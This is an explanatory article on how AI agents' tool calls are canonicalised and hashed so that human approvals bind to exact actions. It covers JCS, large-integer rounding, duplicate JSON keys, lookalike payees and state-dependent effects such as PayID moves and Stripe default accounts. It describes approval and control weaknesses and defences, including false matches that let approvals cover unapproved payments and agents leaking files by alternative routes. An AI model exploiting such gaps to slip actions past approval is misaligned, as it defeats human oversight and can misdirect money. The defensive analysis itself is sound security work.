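# Canonical forms for AI agents' tool calls: identical encodings, equivalent effects and the reuse of approvals

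## What is an agent's approval attached to?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by using tools, for example to search a database, send an email, edit a file or move money. Each use begins with a *tool call*, a request to run one named tool with given arguments. Some actions are expensive or hard to undo, so many agents wait for permission from a person or a policy before taking them. The recorded decision is an *authorization*, or an *approval* when it came from a person. Before running a call, the software has to check that it is the one that was authorized, which it does by comparing representations of the two. A *canonical form* is the single representation that a system uses for all the calls it treats as the same.

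*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. Depending on the product, an approval may cover a whole session, a tool, or one exact set of arguments. A person who approves the payment tool for a session has in effect approved every payment the agent makes in that session.

### One transfer from start to finish

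Suppose a company's agent handles invoices, and the model reads one for $500 payable to a supplier. The model proposes the payment but cannot make it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation and returns the result. That code usually belongs to the application around the model, the *host program*. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps: the application sends the model a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes the code, sends back the output, and receives either a final answer or more calls.

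The request arrives as JSON, a text format that writes data as named fields with values. For the supplier's invoice it might read:

```json
{
  "name": "transfer_funds",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "supplier-208",
    "amount": "500.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used protocol for connecting models to tools, also prescribes a name plus an object of arguments. Every tool comes with a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the arguments it expects. The schema for this tool would list three required text fields. A host that checks the call against it will catch a missing currency but not the wrong supplier, since any well-formed payee fits. In *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, an individual proposal circulated as an Internet-Draft, Das (2026) likewise points out that payment arguments can be valid under the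 schema and still pay the wrong vendor.

So the host holds the call and seeks approval. The reference design of Kodathala and colleagues is one careful way to do this. A gateway, on a machine that the agent cannot reach, rewrites the call as a descriptor that records details including the tool, the class of effect (here a payment), the arguments with their types, the payee and the session. The descriptor leaves out any explanation the agent gives for the payment. The gateway then encodes the descriptor as bytes and applies SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that returns a 256-bit *digest* for an input of any length. Equal bytes always give equal digests, and the design relies on nobody being able to find two different inputs with the same digest. A digest can therefore stand in for the whole descriptor in a signature or a database.

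Next the gateway checks its policy, which allows the call, denies it or requires an approval. If approval is required, the gateway stores the pending request and gives the agent only an identifier. The user's phone shows the payee and amount on a card that trusted code has built from the descriptor. If the user agrees, a key on the phone signs a message that includes the digest. The agent then retries with the identifier, and the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored descriptor. If the agent also sends arguments with the retry and their digest differs from the approved one, the gateway refuses the payment. Otherwise the payment reaches the *sink*, the system that carries out the action, here the bank's payment service.

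In other designs, the issuer hands over a *token*, a small piece of data that represents the authorization, and whatever guards the sink checks it when the call arrives. The check changes little. In Das's version, the host hashes the live arguments by the same method as before, compares the digests, and refuses the call if they differ. It also refuses if the authorization has expired, has already been used, or belongs to another sink. When the model emits several calls in one message, each needs its own authorization, so permission for a search does not also authorize a payout.

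*Binding* an authorization means tying it to one action, so that the system refuses it for any other. The idea appeared first in payment law. Kodathala and colleagues describe European rules under which the code a customer enters for a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. Their own criterion for agents is stricter. They require an approval to be bound to the call's complete effect, because arguments other than the amount and payee can also do damage.

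Agent software often falls short of that. The same researchers audited ten agent runtimes (the libraries that run the loop between model and tools) and could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. Two of the failing runtimes, LangGraph and Agno, executed whatever arguments were in the saved state when the run resumed, so anyone who could alter that state could change the payee after the approval. The audit covers default behaviour, and teams can close several of the gaps by adding their own checks.

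### Why a system compares calls

Most of the literature starts with the purpose of binding, which in its simplest form requires a call to match the approved one exactly. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent authorization, a reviewer can issue a permit for one exact operation with its exact arguments. Agenra rejects a call that doesn't match before evaluating the ordinary policy. The permit works once, and a failed attempt uses it up.

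A second purpose is to enforce a prohibition. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a hook that checks every call against written rules before the tool runs. An example in the specification caps a single payment at $5,000 and a day's payments at $25,000, and a rule can also block payments to any recipient not on an approved list. The $500 transfer is well below the first limit. The recipient rule is harder to apply because the program must determine whether the payee in the call and an entry on the list are the same party, even if the names are spelled differently.

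Some systems limit how many times an approval can be used. *AGATE* (2026), a runtime defence for agents, matches an approval to later calls by the session and a stable digest of the tool and its arguments. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and has an *execution budget* of three, meaning that it can be used three times. If an operator kept these defaults and set no cap on the total amount, the agent could pay the supplier $1,500 on a single approval, unless the system's separate review of repeated effects stopped it.

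Repetition can also happen by accident. In an example from Xu, Fan and colleagues' *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), the bank makes a $500 transfer, the acknowledgement is lost, and the agent asks for the transfer again. A system that tracks only tokens can then issue a fresh token and pay twice. Some sinks are *idempotent*, so repeating a request changes nothing after the first time. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns implementers not to count on this, because the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency and implementers may get it wrong or overlook it. Something in the chain therefore has to recognise the second request as a repeat of the first.

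Finally, an approval may be attached to the record of a call. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. A signature on a log entry proves who signed it, but an auditor also needs to know whether the entry covers the complete request or only a summary. In *CATP*, a system for checking agents' authorization records after the fact, Zhou (2026) tested two actions whose displayed 200-character summaries were identical but whose full digests differed, so an auditor with only the summaries could not have told the actions apart.

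### What "the same" has to mean

All five purposes need a rule for when two calls count as the same, and the rule has to be an *equivalence relation*, which means it meets three conditions. Every call is the same as itself. If x is the same as y, then y is the same as x. If x is the same as y and y is the same as z, then x is the same as z.

The last condition does real work, because it rules out mere closeness. Suppose a system treated two transfers as the same whenever their amounts lay within a dollar of each other. Then $500 would match $501, $501 would match $502, and 4,500 such steps would lead to $5,000. Either the system denies that $500 and $5,000 are the same, in which case its rule is no equivalence relation, or it accepts the whole chain. (A reviewer may still approve "anything up to $501". That is a permission with a limit, and the program checks it by comparing the amount with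 the limit.)

An equivalence relation sorts all possible calls into groups that do not overlap. A canonical form picks one representative for each group, and a *canonicaliser*, written c below, is the program that turns a raw call into the representative of its group. If it works correctly, then for any two calls x and y that it accepts:

**c(x) = c(y) exactly when x and y count as the same.**

With canonical forms, a program can check whether a call matches an earlier one without reasoning about the pair. It computes one form for each call and checks whether the forms, or their digests, are identical. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applies the idea to actions that reach a system by different routes. Two actions match only if both routes produce the same canonical effect and the declared changes at the sink also agree for the system's current state. The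 program rejects malformed, ambiguous or unsupported input without giving it a canonical form. Xu and colleagues also reject ambiguous calls, because a guess would give the call an identity that nobody had established.

A system has a rule for when two calls count as the same, even if its designers never chose one. If it hashes the raw text of a call, two calls are the same when they match character for character. Hashing only the tool name would make all transfers count as the same call.

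### Two ways to be wrong

"Exactly when" sets a condition that runs both ways, so a canonicaliser can fail in two ways. In a *false match*, two calls that differ in a way that matters receive the same canonical form. For example, if a canonicaliser for `transfer_funds` keeps the payee and the amount but drops the currency, transfers of 500 US dollars and 500 Kuwaiti dinars get the same form. An approval for the dollars then also applies to the dinars, which are worth roughly three times as much. A stronger hash function would not help, because it would still receive identical input for both calls and correctly return identical digests. Zhou found an error of this kind in his own system, where the adapter that prepares calls turned different lists of command arguments into the same normalised action before any hashing.

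A *missed match* is the opposite error, in which two calls that should count as the same receive different forms. After the lost confirmation, the agent might write the amount as `"500"` where it had first written `"500.00"`. The bank would treat the two amounts as equal, but a canonicaliser that leaves text fields unchanged would give the calls different forms and therefore different digests. Xu and colleagues call a missed match "evasion" and a false match a "collision".

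A low rate of false matches or of missed matches means little on its own, because a canonicaliser can easily eliminate either error by making more of the other. One that returns its input unchanged never produces a false match, but it misses every match between calls that are worded differently. One that maps all calls to a single form never misses a match, but it is useless because every call then matches every other.

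Which error does more harm depends on the reason for comparing.

| Purpose of the comparison | Result of a false match | Result of a missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Binding an approval | The approval fits an action that nobody approved | The approver has to answer the same request again |
| Blocking a forbidden payee | The system stops a legitimate payment | The forbidden payment goes through |
| Counting uses | An unrelated call uses up the budget | A repeated call escapes the count |
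| Suppressing duplicates | The system drops a new payment as a repeat | The supplier receives the money twice |
| Keeping an audit record | Two different actions look like one | One action looks like two |

For a list of permitted payees, the second row is reversed, and a false match becomes the dangerous error. Neither strict nor loose comparison is therefore always safer. Strict comparison suits binding approvals to calls, because a miss usually just leads to an extra question. Suppressing duplicates requires a comparison loose enough to match calls that differ only in spelling. A system that uses one digest for both jobs has to meet both requirements.

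Two calls can be compared by their text, their data or their effect. Comparing text is too strict for nearly every purpose, because two JSON texts can list the same fields in a different order. A *deterministic serialisation*, a rule that writes the same data as the same bytes every time, removes that difference, so the calls can be compared as data. It still keeps `"500"` and `"500.00"` apart, because they are different strings. Somebody who knows the payment tool has to state that they mean the same amount, and Xu and colleagues accordingly warn that "deterministic serialization alone is not semantic canonicalization". A broader test is whether two calls have the same *effect*, the security-relevant change that a call makes in the system it acts on. Even this may be too coarse for counting transfers, because if the supplier sends two separate invoices for $500, the company owes two transfers,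 and the calls that make them can have identical text.

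## What does deterministic serialisation guarantee?

A hash of a call's raw text changes whenever the model moves a field or adds a space. Software that hashes or signs JSON therefore often rewrites it first by fixed rules, such as those in Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (2020), also known as RFC 8785. This RFC is an informational document from outside the standards process of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not an Internet standard. JCS is a deterministic serialisation, despite the word "canonicalization" in its name. Its rules fix how a program writes data and include nothing specific to any tool.

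### From a call to its bytes

Suppose a payment tool takes the amount as a number, and the model writes the same payment in two ways:

```json
{"currency":"USD","amount":500.00}
{"amount":5e2,"currency":"USD"}
```

The program first parses each text into data. Rundgren and colleagues accept only part of what JSON's grammar permits. An object may not contain the same field name twice. Text must be valid Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number called its code point. Every number must fit a *double*, the 64-bit floating-point format that JavaScript uses for ordinary numbers. Both `500.00` and `5e2` (5 × 10²) become the double 500, and the parsed data does not keep the original spelling.

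The serialiser then writes the data with only one permitted way to write each value. For numbers, JCS uses JavaScript's algorithm, which produces the fewest significant digits that will read back as the same double. So `500.00` becomes `500`, and in the RFC's examples `4.50` becomes `4.5` and `1E30` becomes `1e+30`. A double can also hold infinity or "not a number", which JSON can't represent, so the program must stop with an error if it encounters either.

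The serialiser puts strings between double quotes. It escapes quotation marks, backslashes and control characters, each in a fixed way, and writes every other character as it is. If the model had written the currency as `"\u0055SD"`, with a numeric escape for the letter U, the serialiser would still output `"USD"`.

JCS sorts fields by name, including those inside nested objects, but leaves list items in place because their order may carry meaning. It compares names as sequences of UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit numbers in which JavaScript and Java represent text. The choice of unit does not affect the order of plain English names, but it can affect names with other characters. In the RFC's test data, an emoji sorts before a Hebrew letter that has a lower code point, because UTF-16 splits the emoji into two units and the first is smaller than the letter's single unit.

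Finally, the serialiser leaves out all whitespace between the parts and encodes the text as UTF-8. Both versions of the payment give the same 31 bytes, shown here as text and in hexadecimal:

```
{"amount":500,"currency":"USD"}

7b 22 61 6d 6f 75 6e 74 22 3a 35 30 30 2c 22 63
75 72 72 65 6e 63 79 22 3a 22 55 53 44 22 7d
```

Texts that serialise to the same bytes have the same digest, so an approval for one also matches the other. The result is different if the tool takes the amount as a string, as `transfer_funds` does. JCS copies a string's characters without interpreting them, so `{"amount":"500.00","currency":"USD"}` is 36 bytes and `{"amount":"500","currency":"USD"}` is 33, and an approval for one still doesn't match the other.

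### The guarantee and its limits

Write p for the parser and s for the serialiser. For any two texts t and u that the scheme accepts:

**s(p(t)) = s(p(u)) exactly when p(t) = p(u).**

Equal data produce identical bytes because the rules allow only one encoding of each value. The output is also valid JSON that parses back to the original data, so two different pieces of data cannot produce the same bytes. The exception is negative zero, which is distinct from zero as a double but which JCS also writes as `0`. A verified erratum to the RFC therefore recommends that parsers report an error for `-0`.

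Apart from that case, JCS produces no false or missed matches among the data it receives. A false match can still arise earlier, if the parser merges two texts that the sink would treat differently. A missed match arises whenever two different pieces of data would have the same effect. The serialiser can't fix either error, because it receives only the parser's output and has no description of the tool.

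CBOR, a binary format with a data model much like JSON's, has rules for deterministic encoding in RFC 8949. According to an IETF draft's summary, these rules generally make the preferred encoding of each item mandatory, require definite lengths, and sort map keys by their encoded bytes. CBOR handles long account numbers better than JCS because it has separate types for integers, big integers and floating-point numbers, all of which *CBOR::Core* (2025) requires programs to support. However, having separate types means someone must decide whether the integer 500 and the floating-point number 500.0 are the same value.

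RFC 8949 leaves some decisions about deterministic encoding to each application. Bormann (2025), in *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)*, argues that this flexibility makes deterministic encoding harder to offer as an option in general-purpose encoders. *dCBOR* (McNally, 2025) narrows the choices so that "semantically equivalent data items" get identical bytes. This equivalence applies only to data items, so a CBOR encoder is no more able than a JCS encoder to determine whether two strings name the same payee.

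### Differences that parsing removes

The rule against duplicate field names shows how much depends on the parser. Suppose the model emits this call:

```json
{"payee":"supplier-208","payee":"supplier-731",
 "amount":"500.00","currency":"USD"}
```

JSON's grammar permits an object to contain the same key twice. JavaScript's built-in parser keeps the last value, while others keep the first or report an error. Rundgren and colleagues forbid duplicate keys, but a serialiser that runs after JavaScript's parser cannot enforce the ban because it receives only one of the values. Suppose a payment call gives the payee as supplier 208 and then as supplier 731. If the host doesn't check for duplicates before parsing and forwards the model's original text to a bank whose parser keeps the first value, the digest covers supplier 731 but the money goes to supplier 208.

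Large integers can disappear in the same way. A double has 53 significant binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is 9007199254740992. Just above that point consecutive doubles are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them:

```
9007199254740992   2^53       a double
9007199254740993   2^53 + 1   not a double
9007199254740994   2^53 + 2   a double
```

Under the standard rounding rule, a tie goes to the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, here the lower one. So if a tool takes account numbers as JSON numbers, `{"account":9007199254740993}` and `{"account":9007199254740992}` both serialise as the second text, and an approval to pay one account matches a payment to the other. The gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Among 18-digit numbers they range from 16 to 128, so more than a hundred consecutive account numbers can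 share a digest.

Whether the RFC forbids such a number depends on how one reads it. Numbers must be "expressible" as doubles, which strictly excludes 9007199254740993 but would also exclude 0.1, which no double represents exactly. The RFC's own sample contains 333333333.33333329, which is serialised as 333333333.3333333 with the comment that numbers are subject to rounding. It is therefore hard to say that a parser breaks the rule by rounding the account number. The guidance on range is clearer. Rundgren and colleagues recommend keeping true integers between −(2⁵³ − 1) and 2⁵³ − 1. The limit is one below 2⁵³ because a program that finds 2⁵³ in a double cannot determine whether the text contained 2⁵³ or 2⁵³ + 1.

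The specification recommends strings for longer or more precise numbers. An appendix requires them for numbers with no natural place in JSON, such as the largest 64-bit integer, and warns that floating-point rounding is poorly suited to money. Strings preserve every digit of `"9007199254740993"`, but as strings, `"500"` and `"500.00"` no longer have the same encoding.

An implementation can easily fail to enforce any of this. The RFC's sample program omits error handling, as a comment in the code states. If a JavaScript host copied it and received an amount of `1.4e+9999`, the parser would turn the amount into infinity, JavaScript's built-in serialiser would write infinity as `null`, and the call would get the same digest as an otherwise identical call whose amount was null. The RFC also presents JCS as a step that a team can add after its existing JSON serialiser, without changing the parser.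 That makes JCS easy to adopt, but the duplicates and the extra digits may be gone before it runs.

Rundgren and colleagues therefore require applications that verify signatures to check the data against the input restrictions, and then against the conventions of their own field, before acting on it. If either check fails, the application must abort. For a tool call, the host needs a parser that rejects duplicate names and a schema that declares account numbers as strings. The host can also send the sink the canonical bytes, which are valid JSON, instead of the model's text. The payment will then match the digest, although it will still be wrong if the parser has rounded an account number.

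### Differences that serialisation keeps

Suppose the payment tool has an optional `memo` field. A call without a memo can omit the field, set it to `null`, or set it to the empty string. JCS produces a different byte sequence for each, though all three probably have the same effect on a transfer. They may have different effects in a tool that edits customer records, where omitting the phone number could keep the old one and `null` could delete it. No general rule can be right for both tools, so the cautious choice is to treat the versions as different. Writing out a default, such as `"currency":"USD"` for a tool that defaults to dollars, also changes the bytes without changing the effect. Only a canonical form written for the particular tool can fill in its defaults.

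Unicode allows strings that look identical but have different bytes. The é in a payee called "Café Supply" can be one character, U+00E9, encoded in UTF-8 as `c3 a9`, or a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301, encoded as `65 cc 81`. Unicode defines normalisation procedures that convert one spelling to the other, but Rundgren and colleagues leave them out and require every component to preserve strings as they are. This can be safer for file names, because many Linux file systems would store two separate files under the two spellings, and merging the spellings could make an approval for one file fit the other. For a payee, though, keeping the spellings distinct may mean that the approver gets a second request that looks exactly like the first.

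Lookalike letters cause the opposite problem. A Cyrillic а (U+0430) is hard to tell from a Latin a (U+0061) in most typefaces, and standard normalisation doesn't merge them. An attacker could register a payee whose name differs from the supplier's only in that letter. The digests would differ, as they should, but a person comparing the two approval cards would probably think the payee was the same.

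Some parsers also introduce differences. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, a program parses the strings `"055"` and `"2019-01-28T07:45:10Z"` in an object into an integer and a date, then writes them back as `"55"` and `"2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z"`. A second program that leaves the strings unchanged computes a different digest, although nobody has altered the data. JCS therefore requires parsers to keep such values as strings and leave any conversion to a later step.

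### What the 2026 drafts for agents hash

Two authors have each used Internet-Drafts to propose rules for hashing agents' actions. Internet-Drafts are working documents that individuals can submit to the IETF, and they expire after at most six months. No IETF working group has adopted any of the drafts described here, and none is a standard.

*JCS Canonicalisation Discipline for Agentic-Payment Receipts* (Hopley, 2026) is a draft about receipts for agents' payments, not about approvals, but its digest has the familiar form SHA-256(JCS(object)). Version 04 was dated 29 May 2026, with a stated expiry date of 30 November. The draft's premise is that two programs can both follow RFC 8785 and still hash the same receipt differently, so a receipt format has to settle certain matters before JCS runs.

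The timestamps `"2026-05-28T12:00:00Z"` and `"2026-05-28T13:00:00+01:00"` name the same instant in two time zones but have different digests. Hopley instead requires an integer that counts milliseconds since the start of 1970. Such integers currently have 13 digits, so a double can represent them exactly. Similarly, a system that accepts `tx_id` as another name for `transaction_id` has to convert the alias to the official name before hashing.

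For money, Hopley recommends a string of digits in the currency's smallest unit, so $500 becomes `"50000"`. That removes the choice between `"500"` and `"500.00"`, but a schema would still have to forbid leading zeros, as in `"050000"`.

Hopley tells verifiers to reject other irregular input too, including duplicate names, missing required fields, values of the wrong type and Unicode strings that are not in the form the schema prescribes. If a verifier quietly repairs such input before computing the digest, an auditor who applies the published rules to the stored data years later will get a different digest.

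The draft also leaves some gaps. It gives no rule for an object that contains both `tx_id` and `transaction_id` with different values. It describes JCS as sorting names by code point, but the RFC sorts by UTF-16 code unit. A programmer who followed the draft's wording could therefore put the emoji and the Hebrew letter in a different order. Perhaps more important for agents, the draft's second digest, `action_ref`, omits the payee and the amount. Hopley computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its scope and a timestamp. Even with deterministic serialisation, two refunds that one agent declares in the same millisecond and scope would share an `action_ref`, regardless of payee or amount.

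Hopley reports a test in which JCS libraries in eight programming languages processed 24 cases and agreed byte for byte on all 192 outputs. He calls the libraries independent, although his list credits Erdtman, a co-author of the RFC, with work on two of them. This is good evidence that existing libraries can produce the same bytes for well-formed input. It does not show whether two receipts with different bytes describe the same payment.

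Das's drafts deal with tool calls directly. The digest covers the arguments, while the tool, the destination and other details go into separate fields of the record that the authorization binds. Some model interfaces deliver the arguments as a string containing JSON, which Das requires the host to parse and canonicalise before hashing the result. The host may hash the raw string only if it can guarantee a single serialisation.

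The method can be JCS or any "documented canonical JSON", and the choice matters when two programs must compute the same digest. Python's standard JSON library, set to sort names and omit spaces, writes the number `500.00` as `500.0`, whereas JCS writes `500`. This difference causes no problem for a host that uses the same method to issue and check an authorization, but a sink that recomputes the digest with the other method will refuse a legitimate payment.

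A companion draft, *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), sets a stricter condition, that changing any argument that matters must change the digest. Hashing with JCS cannot meet this condition if the parser has already rounded 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992. In the tool-call draft, Das lists what a deterministic representation may have to define, including number formats, field types and the treatment of absent, empty and null values. A string and a number may count as equal only where the schema explicitly allows it. These are the right things to define, but the draft leaves most of them to whoever writes the schema. Version 03, dated 5 September 2026, adds a reference implementation that passes ten tests. One checks that field order does not affect the digest, but none of the ten, as Das describes them, involves large integers, nulls, duplicate names or Unicode.

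In Xu and colleagues' prototype, a trusted program first converts the parsed call into a canonical form specific to the tool, and a deterministic encoder then produces the bytes for the digest. A system that relies on JCS alone skips the conversion, so `"500"` and `"500.00"` produce different digests. Only the conversion can merge the two values, which is why Xu and colleagues warned in August 2026 against relying on deterministic serialisation alone.

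## When do two tool calls have the same effect?

Whether a canonicaliser should merge `"500"` and `"500.00"` depends on what the calls containing them would do. Two calls are *effect-equivalent* if they would have the same effect from the same starting state, and *effect-distinct* if their effects differ in a way that matters for authorization. Comparing bytes doesn't reliably show which they are, because calls with different bytes can do the same thing and the effect of a byte-identical call can change over time.

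### Different bytes, same effect

Two calls that list their fields in a different order are the easy case, because JCS removes the difference. Names are harder. Australian banks let customers register a PayID, an email address or phone number that payers can use in place of an account number. According to Suncorp Bank's *Can I have multiple PayIDs?*, a customer can link both an email address and a mobile number to one account. If a supplier has done so, these two calls credit the same account:

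```json
{"payee":"accounts@supplier.example","amount":"500.00","currency":"AUD"}
{"payee":"+61491570006","amount":"500.00","currency":"AUD"}
```

No rule about strings could discover this, because the link exists only in the banks' records. A canonicaliser therefore needs a trusted copy of the relevant entries before it can merge the calls. Web addresses have the same problem. *RFC 3986*, the standard that defines them, points out that comparing two addresses cannot establish that they identify different resources, since the owner of two domain names may serve the same page from both. The standard therefore uses methods that strictly avoid false matches and miss as few real matches as they can.

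Agents routinely produce such variants. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system that controls agents' actions at the point of execution, attributes them to randomness in text generation, changes in prompts, and delegation between agents. Calls that target the same operation can then differ in parameter names, parameter order, which defaults they omit, or the protocol that carries them.

Ordinary synonyms are equivalent only for some tools. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a predicted call is equivalent to a reference call. The model's instructions give "NYC" and "New York" as values with the same meaning. A weather tool would probably return the same forecast for both, but in a sales tax calculator, "New York" might mean the state, where the rate outside the city is different.

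### Same bytes, different effects

The clearest examples of identical calls with different effects involve relative words such as "latest" and "tomorrow". An agent asks to delete the latest file in a folder, which is an old draft. If a colleague uploads a signed contract before the call runs, the call deletes the contract instead, though its arguments are still `{"which":"latest"}`. Similarly, a call to cancel "tomorrow's" deliveries cancels Tuesday's if it runs late on Monday and Wednesday's if it runs after midnight.

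The effect of a call can also change when the call contains no relative word. Westpac's *How do I move my PayID® to another bank?* explains that payments keep arriving at the customer's Westpac account until another bank registers the PayID, and that the customer has 14 days to complete the move. If a supplier is moving a PayID that is its email address, a company that approves a payment to that address during those days can't tell from the call which account will receive the money.

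Identical calls can have different effects when they leave out an argument. Stripe, the payment company, sends a payout with no destination to the default external account for that currency, according to the comments in Debian's copy of *_payout_create_params.py*, a file from Stripe's Python library. According to Stripe's *Create a bank account*, a newly added account becomes the default if its owner has no other account in the currency, or if the request to add it sets `default_for_currency`. One request that sets `default_for_currency` can therefore redirect every later payout in that currency that omits the destination. The payout calls would be byte-for-byte the same as before, so an approval bound to the digest of `{"amount":50000,"currency":"usd"}` would still match.

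The same file path can also lead to different files at different times. On Unix systems, a symbolic link is a name that points to another file or folder. If `/srv/app/current` points to release 41 when someone approves a change to `/srv/app/current/config.json`, but to release 42 when the call runs, the agent overwrites the configuration of a release the approver never considered.

A canonicaliser that reads only the call must fail in all these cases, however well its author knows the tool, because it always returns the same output for the same text. To distinguish the two deletions, it also needs the state of the system. It could then replace "latest" with the identifier of a particular file, or fill in the account number that the payout omits. These values are correct only for the state in which the canonicaliser looked them up. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the system EffectMatch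 therefore works out the concrete result from the business rules and the state before execution, and it invalidates the approval if the target, its revision or the relevant state has changed by the time the action runs.

### A meeting at nine o'clock

Calendars show how two calls can be equivalent in one form and effect-distinct after a small addition to both. Suppose an agent books a meeting for Tuesday 5 January 2027. It might write the start time in either of these ways:

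```json
{"dateTime":"2027-01-05T09:00:00","timeZone":"Europe/London"}
{"dateTime":"2027-01-05T09:00:00","timeZone":"UTC"}
```

In winter the UK is on Greenwich Mean Time, which for this purpose equals UTC, the international reference time, so both calls book the same hour. A canonicaliser could convert each start time to UTC, drop the zone, and correctly give both calls the same form.

Now let the agent add `"recurrence":["RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY;COUNT=20"]` to each call, which repeats the meeting every week until there have been 20. The syntax follows Google's *Recurring events*. For a repeating event the time zone is no longer optional, according to Google's *Events*, and the service uses it to work out when the repeats fall. UK clocks go forward on the last Sunday in March, as the government's page *The clocks go back 27 October* sets out, and in 2027 that is 28 March. By the clock in London,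 the two series run as follows:

| Meeting | Series set in London time | Series set in UTC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, 5 January | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| 12th, 23 March | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| 13th, 30 March | 09:00 | 10:00 |
| 20th, 18 May | 09:00 | 10:00 |

The first 12 meetings coincide and the last eight are an hour apart. The canonicaliser that handled the single meeting correctly now wrongly treats the two series as the same, so an approval for one would let the agent book the other. This mistake is familiar in calendar software. CalConnect's developer guide *Time Zones* warns that a repeating event moves by an hour at the clock change if a program mishandles its zone. Microsoft's *2.3.1 Time Zones and Daylight Saving Time* lets a program store a meeting in UTC but requires it to store the organiser's zone too, so that it can adjust for the change.

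Checking whether a call contains a recurrence isn't quite enough to tell whether two calls have the same effect either. With `COUNT=12`, both series end on 23 March and every meeting coincides. A canonicaliser could expand each series and compare the dates, though a series with no end date would need another method. Keeping the zone in the canonical form of every series is simpler and only occasionally misses a match.

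Even for the single meeting, the two calls are equivalent only under two assumptions. The first is that the event's time zone field doesn't count as part of the effect. Google lets a single event have its own time zone, so the two calls may leave different records in the calendar. The second is that the rules for British clocks don't change before January. If Parliament adopted year-round summer time before then, 09:00 in London would become 08:00 UTC.

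### Which changes count

The email tool in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) takes its recipients as a list of addresses, with separate lists for cc and bcc. JCS preserves the order of a list. If a manager approves a message to Ana and Ben, and the agent then makes the call with Ben first, the digests differ, but the same two people receive the same text.

Whether the two calls have the same effect depends on what one wants to protect. If the concern is that information might reach the wrong person, the order of the recipients does not matter and the calls are equivalent. If an archive must hold an exact copy of each message, the calls differ because the "To" line has changed. They also differ in an office where people expect the first-named recipient to act, because Ben, not Ana, would now be expected to do the job.

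A *projection* is a rule that keeps only the changes that count from the complete difference between the system before and after a call. A projection for email might keep the text and the set of mailboxes that receive it, which would make the two orders equivalent. But it would also treat the approved call as equivalent to one that moves Ben to bcc, where Ana can't see that Ben got a copy. A better projection would also keep whether each recipient is visible, and ignore only the order within a list.

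The mail server's records differ in all of these cases, so nobody could derive that choice by inspecting them. The PayID example leaves a similar choice open. Moving the PayID to the supplier's new bank changes nothing if the effect is that the supplier receives $500, but it makes the transfer a different payment if the effect is that a particular account receives the money.

### Two definitions

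Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, a design for combining several security controls around one agent, define equivalence in a line. For two actions a and a′:

**a ≡ₑ a′ exactly when Effects(a) = Effects(a′).**

An action is a structured record that includes the tool, operation, resource, destination and parameters. Effects(a) is what happens outside the agent when a sink carries out action a. Two actions a and b are equivalent in effect, written a ≡ₑ b, when Effects(a) = Effects(b). Because this definition uses equality, ≡ₑ is an equivalence relation.

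Zheng and Yang use the definition to find every route to a harmful result. An agent that isn't allowed to email a confidential file could still leak it through a web request, a browser, a shell command or another agent. These actions look nothing alike, so a control on the email tool alone would miss most of them. The definition puts them in one group, and all of them must then pass the same kind of check.

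The definition doesn't specify how much detail Effects records, so a system could treat the two orders of Ana and Ben as equivalent or as distinct and satisfy it either way. The formula also leaves out the state of the system. The effect of a payout without a destination depends on which account is the default, so Effects(a) has no definite value until someone specifies that account. Zheng and Yang's system deals with part of this. When it replaces a payee's alias with a concrete address, it requires a signed statement of the mapping from a trusted directory, with an expiry date.

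Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang make the state explicit in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*. Their definition belongs to a *profile*, P, which is a versioned description of one deployment and lists every route by which an action may reach a sink. Leaving out the bookkeeping for actions that arrive in several pieces, the system handles an action in three steps:

```
normalise    T(r, a, S)   =  e
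carry out    Step(S, e)   =  (S⁺, ρ)
project      Δ(S, S⁺, ρ)  =  the change that counts
```

Here r is the route, and a is the concrete action on it, such as a command, a tool call or a form that the agent submits in a window. S is the authoritative state before the action, as held by the system that owns the data, not by the agent. T is the normaliser for the route, which serves as a canonicaliser. Its output e is the canonical effect, a record of ten fields: the principal (the party for whom the agent acts), the operation, the resource, the recipient, any further fields, the quantity, the purpose, the class of data, a key for the piece of state involved, and the sink.

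Step describes the sink. It starts from S, carries out e, and ends in a new state S⁺ with a receipt ρ. Δ is the projection, which keeps the security-relevant part of the change. A last symbol, Ω, stands for the profile's definitions of the canonical effects and of Δ. For two actions on routes that the profile lists:

**(r₁, a₁) ≡ (r₂, a₂) at S exactly when e₁ = e₂ and Δ₁ = Δ₂.**

Zhu and Wang attach Ω, P and S to the ≡ sign as a reminder that whether two actions are equivalent depends on all three. The condition on Δ applies whenever at least one of the two actions would go through from S.

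In the Stripe case, whether two calls match depends on the state, here which account is the default. One call requests a $500 payout with no destination, and another requests the same payout to account A. While A is the default, both calls send the money to A, and they match because a normaliser that fills in the missing argument gives both the recipient A. If the default changes to account B, the first call's recipient becomes B and the calls no longer match.

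Without the state in the definition, two calls could each have the same effect as a third but not the same effect as each other. Say the supplier's email address leads to account A on Monday and account B on Tuesday. A payment to the address would be the same as a payment to A and also the same as a payment to B, so paying A would have to be the same as paying B, which is false on both days. With the state in the definition, the first match holds on Monday and the second on Tuesday, so together they don't imply that paying A is the same as paying B.

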